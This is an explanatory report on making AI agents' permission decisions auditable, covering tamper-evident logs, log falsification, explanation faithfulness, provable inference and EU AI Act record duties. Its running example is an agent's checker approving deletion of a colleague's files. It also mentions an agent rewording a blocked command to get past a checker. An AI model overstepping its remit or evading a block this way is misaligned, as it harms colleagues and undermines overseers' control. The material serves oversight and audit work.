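| 1 | Clear temporary folder: allow | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Delete stale files, including the colleague's: allow | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | Run tests: allow | 9c07 | e52b |
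| 4 | Upload results: allow | e52b | 7d60 |

Suppose a manager later changes entry 2 to add that the employee confirmed the deletion. The hash of entry 2 becomes 41d8, but entry 3 still contains 9c07, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. The manager could update the value in entry 3, but that changes entry 3's hash, which entry 4 contains. After rewriting both, the manager has a consistent chain that ends in a different value, such as b913. An auditor who wrote down the original final value, 7d60, the evening before would notice the change, but without such a note the rewritten chain would pass.

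Checking a long chain is slow because the auditor may have to recalculate the hash of every entry after the disputed one. A Merkle tree shortens the work. Software hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that record 2 is in a log of four records, the employer supplies the record, the hash of record 1, and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The colleague's lawyer hashes record 2, combines the result with the hash of record 1, combines that with the hash of records 3 and 4, and checks whether the final hash matches the root.

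Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to this proof. Twenty doublings turn one record into 1,048,576, so the proof for one record among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

The employer, as the log's operator, can sign the latest root or chain hash and publish it as a checkpoint. Only the employer holds the private key needed to make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it, so the employer can't easily deny having issued the checkpoint. But it could rewrite the log and sign the new version too. It could also keep two versions, showing one to the colleague and the other to an insurer.

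To rule this out, an outside witness has to keep a copy of each checkpoint. The witness can be an auditor, a public blockchain, or a time-stamping service, which signs the checkpoint together with the time. The witness never has to see the decisions.

These ideas are older than AI agents. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to protect logs on a machine that an attacker might capture. The attacker can't read the entries written before the break-in, or change or destroy them without detection. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, went further by treating the party that keeps the log as untrusted. In Crosby and Wallach's design, auditors challenge that party to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the current log is consistent with what they saw before. A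 tree of hashes keeps these proofs short. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees in the same way, as Nordberg (2014) pointed out in the mailing-list post *Auditable logs?*

Recent tests on agent logs show that an outside copy can expose tampering that the log's own hashes miss. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Adding Merkle trees exposed those changes too. But a second, internally consistent version of the log went undetected until the researchers compared it with checkpoints on a blockchain. The simulated edits apparently left later hashes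 unchanged, which makes them easier to detect. A dishonest operator would recalculate those hashes and so produce a second consistent version.

A checkpoint kept outside the log protects only the entries it covers. In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) kept a checkpoint of the first 400 entries in a 600-entry log. It revealed the deletion when the log was cut to 350 entries, but not when it was cut to 550.

### What belongs in a decision record

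Hashes protect only what the employer chose to record. For the office case, a useful decision record would contain the following.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | The employee's exact words, their identity and the time |
| Proposed action | The full delete command, with every file path and, if available, each file's owner |
| Everything the checker saw | The complete text it received, including its instructions |
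| Rule and model versions | The block rules and exceptions in force, the checker's model and the version of Claude Code |
| Settings | The permission mode, and the temperature and seed if the provider exposes them |
| Verdict | Allowed at the first stage, with no written reasoning |
| Human override | None here. Otherwise, the approver's name, the prompt they saw and the time |
| Chain of delegation | Who passed the task to whom, from the employee to the delete tool |

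Flight Recorder's format also covers what ran and what changed as a result, so an investigator can compare the approved command with the executed one. For human approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues want a signature that ties the approver to the specific action, along with the prompt the approver saw, which would show how much information they had.

The delegation field matters most when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe authority as passing from a human user through the deployer, the main agent and any sub-agents to the tool. If the record names only the last agent, an investigator can't tell whether the employee's request covered the deletion or a sub-agent widened the request.

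A saved chat may not match what the checker saw. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) therefore propose adding a log entry whenever content enters or leaves an agent's working text. The entry would include any user limits that a summary dropped. When a model performs a check, the software would also save that model's prompt and output.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 120 simulated runs with planted faults, such as a summary that omitted a user's limit. In 98.3% of runs, their full records identified the exact step that caused the fault, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Without the fields that trace where content came from, the figure fell to 48.3%. The researchers wrote both the recording software and the faults, and every fault was of a kind the records were designed to trace, so real failures would probably be harder to trace.

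They would also count how many times the agent has used each approval. An agent that retries a task or restarts after a crash can carry out one approved action several times. If the log contains one approval and three deletions, an investigator needs to know whether the approval covered all three.

Separate fields make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the record of the rule check on one destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct entry. A mature commercial logging system might have done better than the plain log.

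### Five conditions for an audit

Even a detailed record may not let an auditor reach a conclusion. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that they consider jointly necessary:

- Action recoverability: the auditor can reconstruct what the agent did, including which files it deleted.
- Lifecycle coverage: the record includes the surrounding steps, such as blocked attempts, retries and approvals.
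- Policy checkability: the auditor can determine from the record whether the action complied with a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution: the auditor can trace the action back through the tools and agents to whoever set the task.
- Evidence integrity: the auditor can detect later changes to the record.

Lifecycle coverage, which includes recording blocked attempts as well as completed actions, is easy to overlook. If the checker blocked the agent's first delete command and then allowed a reworded one, a log of only completed actions would show one approved deletion. The auditor would not learn from it that the agent had gotten around a block.

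The paper's main formal result concerns policy checkability. An auditor who checks a record against a rule can find that the action complied, that it broke the rule, or that the question is undecidable from the record. If the rule requires a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the result is always undecidable.

Suppose the employer allows agents to delete only files belonging to the person who made the request. If the log has no field for a file's owner, the auditor can't apply that rule to any deletion, however many the employer logged. The auditor may not be able to look up the owner later either, because that information may have disappeared with the file. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not deep, but it means someone has to think of the field before anything goes wrong.

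Incomplete logs already cause false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule-based monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the monitor flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

The result applies only to rules that software can check mechanically. Software cannot check in this way whether the employee meant "only mine". Even with an added field for the owner, the auditor would still have to interpret the request.

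Nian and colleagues also rank evidence integrity on four levels: no protection, a log that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and signed entries. The ranking leaves out who holds the signing key and the checkpoints. A signed log reaches the top level even if the employer could rewrite and re-sign all of it, so the colleague would also need to ask for an outside copy.

The researchers built Aegis, a tool that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against rules and writes signed, hash-chained records, and they measured the delay it adds. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. These figures include the rule check, so logging alone would take less time. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay. Aegis meets four of the five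 conditions. It only partly meets the fifth, responsibility attribution, because it records which agent acted but not the full chain of delegation. Nian and colleagues have not yet tested all five conditions on one system in a complete audit.

### Who signs, and who holds the copy

Flight Recorder and CATP are working prototypes. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a common format. SCITT is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) framework for signed statements. The proposal is one person's draft, and the IETF, an internet standards body, has not adopted it.

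| System | What gets a signature | Who holds the log | What outsiders hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight Recorder | The blockchain transaction that carries each batch's checkpoint | The operator | Checkpoints, on a public blockchain |
| CATP | A receipt for one decision | The user's own machine | Nothing by default, or a checkpoint if the operator publishes one |
| SCITT profile | Each authorization record and periodic checkpoints | The issuer or a third party | Varies. Munoz's software sends checkpoints to time-stamping services and an outside store |

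CATP works with Claude Code and Codex. Before either one runs a command, CATP checks it against written rules and saves its decision to disk. If it can't save the decision, it blocks the command. It can later issue a signed receipt that ties the decision to the command and to the rules in force at the time. Checking the command and saving the decision added about 85 milliseconds per command on Zhou's test machine, excluding the time to issue a receipt.

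Zhou's tests also show that a valid signature does not prove that a receipt matches the log. A receipt repeats details from the log entry, but CATP's original verification software did not compare all of them, so it accepted correctly signed receipts whose verdict, tool, reason, rule or time contradicted the log. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the software rejected the same receipts.

Another problem arises before anything is signed, when CATP's Codex component joins the parts of a command with spaces. A command to delete one file called "old notes" would therefore get the same hash as a command to delete two files called "old" and "notes". Zhou demonstrated the fault with artificial print commands and didn't show that it occurs in real Codex sessions.

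In the SCITT profile, one company may both issue the records and run the log, as long as it discloses this. Munoz acknowledges that such an operator could show different versions of the log to different people, and recommends outside witnesses. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a complementary format for recording what an agent did after the authorization decision, and has an independent "Evidence Custodian" keep the log. That arrangement would suit a dispute between an employer and its staff better, though the employer would still supply the entries.

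None of these three systems has a standard field for the full text that an AI checker read. CATP records the verdicts of its own written rules, and the SCITT profile requires fields including the policy's version and a hash of the request. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), a companion to Munoz's draft, summarises the minimum audit fields in another IETF proposal, which cover the agent, the person it acts for, the action, the decision and the time, but not the checker's input. An employer that adopted one of these formats unchanged could prove that the checker allowed the deletion, but not what the checker had read. Shah and Kathrotia's design comes closest to what the office case needs because it keeps the checking model's prompt and output.

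### What the colleague could check

Suppose the employer logged the deletion accurately at 14:03, and a time-stamping service signed a checkpoint covering that entry at 14:10. The colleague's lawyer could verify the record using the 20 or so hashes and the service's copy of the checkpoint, without seeing anyone else's decisions. If the employer later inserted a 14:02 confirmation from the employee, the log's root hash would no longer match the signed checkpoint.

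The chain also fixes the order in which the software wrote the entries. An investigator could see, for example, that the checker's approval came before a warning from the employee. But agents can run several commands at once, so Flight Recorder labels commands that ran together to keep readers from assuming that the first one in the log caused the next.

The outside time stamp proves only that the entry existed by 14:10. The recorded time of 14:03 comes from the employer's own clock. To also establish an earliest time, the employer could copy the previous time stamp into the log before adding new entries. Nobody could have predicted that stamp, so any entry chained after it must have been added after the stamp was issued.

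More frequent checkpoints leave less time to alter an entry before a witness has a copy, but they cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a test network and assumed fees to project the costs for an agent that produces one event a second. A checkpoint every 100 events would leave a gap of 100 seconds and cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A checkpoint every 1,000 events would leave a gap of 17 minutes and cost about 23 cents per 100,000 events on the cheaper network.

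Most employers probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten sufficient for internal audits. If both sides already trust the same auditor or time-stamping service, relying on it may be cheaper and simpler. The researchers see a public blockchain as justified when organisations have a dispute and didn't agree on a neutral party beforehand, but they did not test the alternatives.

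### Privacy and deletion

A complete record of what the checker saw may include private messages, customers' names and the contents of files. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need, and it gives people the right to have their data erased in some circumstances. A log that nobody can alter without being noticed seems to conflict with both rules.

The usual solution is to keep the contents out of the log. Flight Recorder puts only hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, into the chain, and stores the encrypted contents separately. The operator can then delete the contents without breaking the chain. The hash still shows that a record existed, and anyone who kept a copy can use the hash to prove the copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the contents from the hash.

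A hash can still reveal personal data if there are few possible values. Suppose the log contains the hash of a file owner's name, and the company has 500 employees. Anyone with the staff list can hash all 500 names and look for a match. Munoz warns of the same risk for short or predictable prompts, and recommends adding a random value or a secret key to the hash calculation.

An auditor can still check the ownership rule without learning any names if the employer replaces the identities of the requester and the file's owner with keyed hashes that use the same key. Equal hashes then mean that the two are the same person. Hashing doesn't work for the employee's request, because an auditor has to read it to judge what it covered.

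Encryption can also limit what an auditor sees. Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But the software calculates these keys from a shared key for the batch, and a court that obtained the batch key could open every event in the batch.

The same design complicates deletion. Destroying one event's key achieves little while the operator can recalculate it from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator must destroy or replace the batch key, which means re-encrypting any events it wants to keep. Their formulas derive the batch key from a master secret, so the operator would have to deal with that too. The researchers don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, because that depends on the jurisdiction, how long the operator keeps data, and whether the remaining details can still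 identify someone.

Correcting a record is easier than erasing it. In Racioppi's Mandato system, old entries stay unchanged, so a person who later approves a blocked action adds a signed entry saying so. An employer could correct an owner's name the same way, though the wrong name would remain in the older entry until someone deleted that entry's contents.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not reconciled detailed audit records with data minimisation. Removing a field protects privacy but can make a rule undecidable, and deleting the contents early has a similar effect. If the employer erased the contents after a month and the colleague first noticed the files were missing in week six, the employer could still use the log to prove that a decision had been made, but could no longer show what the checker had read.

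## What can such a log not show?

Hashes and signatures protect log entries only after the software has written them, so they don't reveal an event that the software left out or an entry that was false from the start. An employer could keep every entry, have every checkpoint timestamped within minutes, and still give the colleague a misleading log. Hashes and signatures also offer little protection when the party under suspicion controls the log.

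### Events that never reached the log

Suppose the agent deleted 40 of the colleague's files with two commands, 20 files each, and the software recorded only the first command. The log would show 20 deletions and its hash chain would verify, so a colleague who reported losing 40 files would appear to be exaggerating.

Real logs already have gaps like this. The program that runs an agent's commands, often called the harness, usually writes the log too. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one command per turn. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single command, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked commands that the model had issued. Such gaps were less common overall. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled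 a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, and nothing in a record shows whether it is one of the 33.

### Entries that were false when written

A bug could make the harness record that the employee confirmed the deletion when the employee had only closed a window. Unlike a manager's later edit, this false entry is in the log before the software calculates its hash, so the hash chain and the outside time stamp protect it as they would a true one. Dai and colleagues set up a harness called aider to keep a hash chain and write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

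Careful reading does not reliably reveal that a record has been altered. In one study, researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, then showed the altered copies and the originals separately to three AI models and a group of people. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. The human readers, judging by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to spot, so clumsier tampering might be easier to notice.

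A second record worked much better. The researchers logged the traffic between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed, and kept this log where the harness couldn't write. Software then compared the two records in both directions. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

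In the office case, a second record of file changes would show the 20 missing deletions. It probably wouldn't show the false confirmation, because the employee's click reaches only the harness. Detecting that would require a separate record of approvals.

### An employer that controls the log

If the employer runs both the harness and the second record, it can falsify both. If it also holds the signing key and every checkpoint, it can sign the altered log.

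The model's provider may hold independent evidence. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and all of them matched their second record exactly. If Anthropic still had its copy of the checker's input and verdict, the colleague's lawyer could use it to test the employer's version. That copy would not show what happened to the files afterwards, and Anthropic would have its own interest in the outcome if the colleague blamed the checker.

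The employer could also keep two versions of the log. In the earlier example, the true chain ended in 7d60 and the version with an added confirmation ended in b913. Suppose the employer gives the colleague's auditor the version ending in b913, so that the employee takes the blame. It gives the insurer's auditor the one ending in 7d60, so that the loss looks like a software error. Each auditor recalculates the hashes, verifies the signature and finds nothing wrong. A time stamp alone doesn't prevent this, because a time-stamping service signs any hash it receives and would stamp both.

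The auditors would discover the split if they compared what the employer had shown them. Two different final hashes for a log of the same length, both signed by the employer, prove that the employer showed them different histories, but not which history is true. A witness could prevent the split by remembering the last checkpoint it signed and refusing to sign any new one that doesn't extend it, as long as both auditors reject checkpoints without that witness's signature.

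### Which claims can a record settle?

Organisations often make claims about their controls, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records can then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

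Contradicting a claim is easier than supporting it. If the employer claims that its agents delete only the requester's own files, one reliable record of an agent deleting someone else's file disproves the claim. Zhao proves that support is harder by comparing two possible histories. For this claim, the agent makes three deletions in the first history, all of the employee's own files. In the second, it makes the same three deletions and also deletes the colleague's files, but the log doesn't record that deletion. The claim is true only in the first history, yet the log and its signatures are identical in both. A rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict on both histories, so it can never safely find the claim supported.

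Supporting the claim that the log includes every deletion requires a record that the agent and its operators don't write and that would show any deletion they left out. A log that a separate team keeps on the file server might be sufficient, although the colleague may not consider a team at the same employer independent enough. Zhao applies this reasoning to six common claims.

| Claim | What would settle it | Needs a record the agent doesn't write? | What stays out of reach |
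|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | The versions of the model, tools and controls in the run's record match those in force | No | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | Each action matches an entry in a record that all such actions must reach | Yes | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | A separate server holds a prior approval covering each action and its details | Yes | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
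| The agent follows a given policy | The policy's text and version, applied to records of actions and approvals | Yes | Rules that need interpretation, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Another party's checkpoint confirms the entries, and a second record confirms that none are missing | Yes | Events that no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions | A repeat of the test on the named version, compared with a trivial method | No | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

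In Zhao's invented example, an agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks to confirm in its chat window. The mail gateway shows that the email went out, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the missing approval contradicts the firm's claim about its emails. The click may have been sincere, but the agent's interface wrote the only record of it. An approval on a separate server could also protect the colleague's files if it listed the exact files to delete, and the employee could approve the whole list at once.

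### Why did the checker allow it?

Suppose the deletion had reached the second stage of auto mode, and the checker had written that the user asked for stale files to be deleted and that these files were stale. The log could prove that the checker wrote this explanation, but not that the explanation describes what led to the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. The checker might have approved the deletion because the folder was called "tmp", which its explanation doesn't mention.

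Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions using it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 experiment found that reasoning models mentioned relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for what caused models' behaviour in cases where nobody had planted a cause. Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. They also found cases in which a reasoning model's written reasoning did not accurately reflect the cause of its behaviour. The researchers gave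 an AI investigator three tools for reading a model's internal activity, but none made it better at predicting which changes to a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own decisions help people or programs predict the models' behaviour, though some explanations are highly misleading. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models explained themselves more faithfully. But one style of prompt made the explanations look more like human reasoning while making them less faithful, so a more convincing explanation is not necessarily more faithful.

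An employer can therefore use the checker's reason as a lead. To test whether the folder's name mattered, it could change the name and rerun the check many times with each version. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at about one to two dollars. The employer would learn less by asking the first stage to justify its single token, because asking for an explanation can change the decision, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

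### Checking facts instead of reasons

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that a server check the factual parts of an agent's explanation and give the rest no authority. With each proposed action, the agent fills in a form stating the purpose, the tool, the rule that permits it, the resources affected, the risk and any untrusted material involved. The server compares the form with facts it holds itself, such as the current policy and a stored certificate of what the user asked for. It denies the action if they conflict, and sends it to a person if information is missing or uncertain. If everything matches, the action must still pass the ordinary permission checks, so the form can't give the agent extra authority.

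The actual quantity can't exceed the claimed quantity, which can't exceed what the user's certificate permits. If the agent proposes to delete 40 files but claims 20, the server denies the command because the form understates its effect. The server also denies the command if the agent claims 40 but the certificate permits only 25.

The system gave the specified result in all 136 scenarios Zhu and Wang wrote for it and let through none of 96 serious contradictions. Agreement was lower when hosted AI models filled in the forms, at 152 of 224 attempts under the current version. The method also assumes that the server's facts are correct and that no action can bypass it. In the office case, the method would protect the colleague's files only if the certificate limited the deletion to the employee's own files and the server knew who owned each file.

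### Did the named model produce the verdict?

A decision record can name the checker's model, but whoever runs the model supplies that name. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't check whether a routing service has secretly substituted another model to save money. In the office case, a cheaper model might have approved a deletion that the named one would have blocked.

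One way to check is to rerun the model and allow for small numerical differences. The verifier takes the saved input, output and seed, and tests whether the named model would plausibly have chosen each output token. A model can process existing text in parallel, so this is typically three to ten times faster than generating the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, which almost perfectly distinguishes a model from a compressed version of itself within 300 tokens. But the first stage of Claude Code's checker outputs only one token, which gives the test very little data.

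A related method needs as few as two tokens, but the provider must also supply a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. With some fingerprint methods, a dishonest provider could write any text, calculate a matching fingerprint afterwards and pass the check. Rerunning also requires the model's weights, the full input and the seed. Song (2026) observes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have these. The colleague's lawyer would therefore need the provider's cooperation or an auditor with access.

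Hardware attestation doesn't require a rerun. A secure part of the server's hardware measures the software the server has loaded and signs the result, and an outsider verifies the signature. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research on encrypting data so that it can be read only within servers that can be proven trustworthy. Attestation needs no lengthy proof for each answer, so its main requirement is suitable hardware. According to Song, it depends on particular graphics chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The outsider must also trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip resists attacks that extract secrets indirectly.

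A cryptographic proof removes the need for that trust. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of model weights, and later supplies a proof that the committed model computed a given output from a given input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. Anthropic released one system, FlashProve, in November 2026. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another and compares the two. Pogorelec (2026) reports FlashProve's slowdown in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

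| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, about 401 billion parameters | Qwen models of about 32 billion parameters |
| Text covered | 1,024 tokens, with one output token checked by default | Up to 16,384 tokens, with every output token checked |
| Time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
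| Hides the model's weights | Yes | No |

The slowdowns aren't directly comparable because the two projects measured them against different software. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. At that rate, proving 10,000 authorization decisions a month would cost $640, and more if the checker's inputs were longer. An employer could presumably save the inputs and pay for a proof only when someone disputes a decision.

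Both systems prove the output of a modified model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which removes the rounding differences between runs. In Solberg's main test, the modified model's first choice of token matched the ordinary model's at only 86.3% of positions. Unless a provider ran the modified model as its live checker, the proof might concern a verdict that the checker never gave. FlashProve's default check of one token would suit the first stage of auto mode, but its input length of 1,024 tokens is probably too short for the checker's instructions and a long session. Sable handles longer inputs, but its proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, so it suits openly available models.

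Checking only a sample of the computation is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and proves sampled parts of it. An older system's full proof takes 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B. Song's design also checks only a sample and leaves the ordinary model unchanged. But by default, it can accept a response in which just under half of the tokens break the model's token-sampling rule. If a checker writes 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, a provider could change "block" to "allow" and the response would still pass verification.

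### A faithful record of a bad decision

Suppose independent records show that the employer's log is complete, and a proof shows that the named model read the saved input and approved the deletion. This establishes what the checker did, but not that it had authority to do it. An administrator may have chosen auto mode for work in the shared folder, or the employee's session may have started in it by default, without anyone choosing it. If the employee had no right to delete a colleague's work, neither did a checker that approved actions on the employee's behalf.

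Whether the approval was right depends on whose files the employee meant and on what people in that office normally expect of one another. The log contains the words "stale files" but not what the employee meant by them, so someone would have to ask the employee, and ask their colleagues how they would have understood the phrase. Even a finding that the deletion complied with policy might not settle the matter, because the employer would still have to justify the policy to the colleague.

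## What records does the law require, and will a court rely on them?

The employer in the office case may have no legal duty to log the checker's decisions. The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires AI systems to produce such records, but the requirement applies only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. An employer that keeps a log anyway has to persuade a court that the log is genuine and its entries are true.

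### Does an access checker count as high-risk?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. The first covers products that need an outside assessment under EU product law, such as many medical devices, and the AI components that keep them safe. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas that include employment, education and law enforcement. Neither mentions permission checkers, so whether a checker is high-risk depends on what it is meant to approve.

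The checker that approved the deletion of the colleague's files is almost certainly not high-risk, even though the Act's definition of a safety component mentions risks to property and files are arguably property. That definition matters only for regulated products and critical infrastructure such as the water supply, and a shared office folder is neither.

A checker built to allow or block each rejection that a hiring agent proposes is probably high-risk, because Annex III covers AI intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect this classification under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) adds that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes the final choice.

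Gowling WLG, another law firm, reads the draft as ruling out an argument the developer could make, that the checker only guards the agent and evaluates nobody. In its reading, splitting a system into modules does not avoid the classification, and regulators must assess multi-agent systems from end to end. A general checker that reviews every agent in a company is a harder case than one designed for hiring, because its intended purpose isn't specific to employment.

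These readings are based on a draft. The Commission says in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

An employer can also make a system high-risk by changing its purpose. If an employer connects a general coding agent to its recruitment files and uses it to screen applicants, the Act may treat the employer as the new provider, the party responsible for the system's design and documentation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the original provider must then supply documents, disclose known failure modes and give technical access. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly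 specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the employer could be responsible for logging a checker that it has no means of inspecting.

### What companies must log, and for how long

*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The requirement covers events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

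The provider of a hiring checker has to work out which fields to log from the general purposes in Article 12. The provider might record the time and verdict of each check but not the text that the checker read. A regulator could object that nobody can identify risky approvals from such a log, but Article 12 does not expressly require the full input. It also does not mention hash chains, signatures or outside witnesses.

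Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of Article 19. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. A rejected applicant who first suspects discrimination eight months later may find that both companies have deleted their logs. Whether the deletion was lawful would depend on what period suits a hiring system.

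Having a retention policy may not be enough either. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that mid-sized companies usually have one but often can't prove that it covers the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. Nine days earlier, the EU published a regulation that postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance too costly.

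The delay may last much longer for existing systems. A system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The law firm Cooley explains that a unit counts as already on the market if the provider sold one of the same type and model before the deadline. A private employer could therefore use a hiring checker launched in November 2027 for years without any logging duty under the Act. Providers replace their models often, so they and regulators will probably disagree about which updates count as significant.

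### The right to an explanation

A log helps a rejected applicant only if someone has to explain the decision to them. The AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*) gives people a right to an explanation if a decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions that a deployer based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

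It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. An applicant could argue that a hiring checker already appears in Annex III, and the employer could reply that no system on that list is legally high-risk until December 2027.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may therefore add little to the GDPR. Article 15 of the GDPR already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 restricts.

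The Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might help.

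Dun & Bradstreet also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't automatically exclude every explanation that would reveal a trade secret.

### What a deployer could tell the applicant

Suppose the hiring agent proposed to reject an applicant for lacking a required certificate, and the checker allowed it. The employer could disclose the personal data that each model received, the recruiter's instructions, the rules in force, the checker's verdict, and whether a person reviewed it. It would not need to disclose the models' weights, which few applicants could use.

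The employer could also rerun the check with one fact changed, which fits the court's suggestion. For example, it might report that the checker allowed the rejection in 48 of 50 runs with the original application and in 3 of 50 with the certificate added. It would have to state the number of runs and whether it used the same model version. This would be a more reliable explanation than the checker's own written reason.

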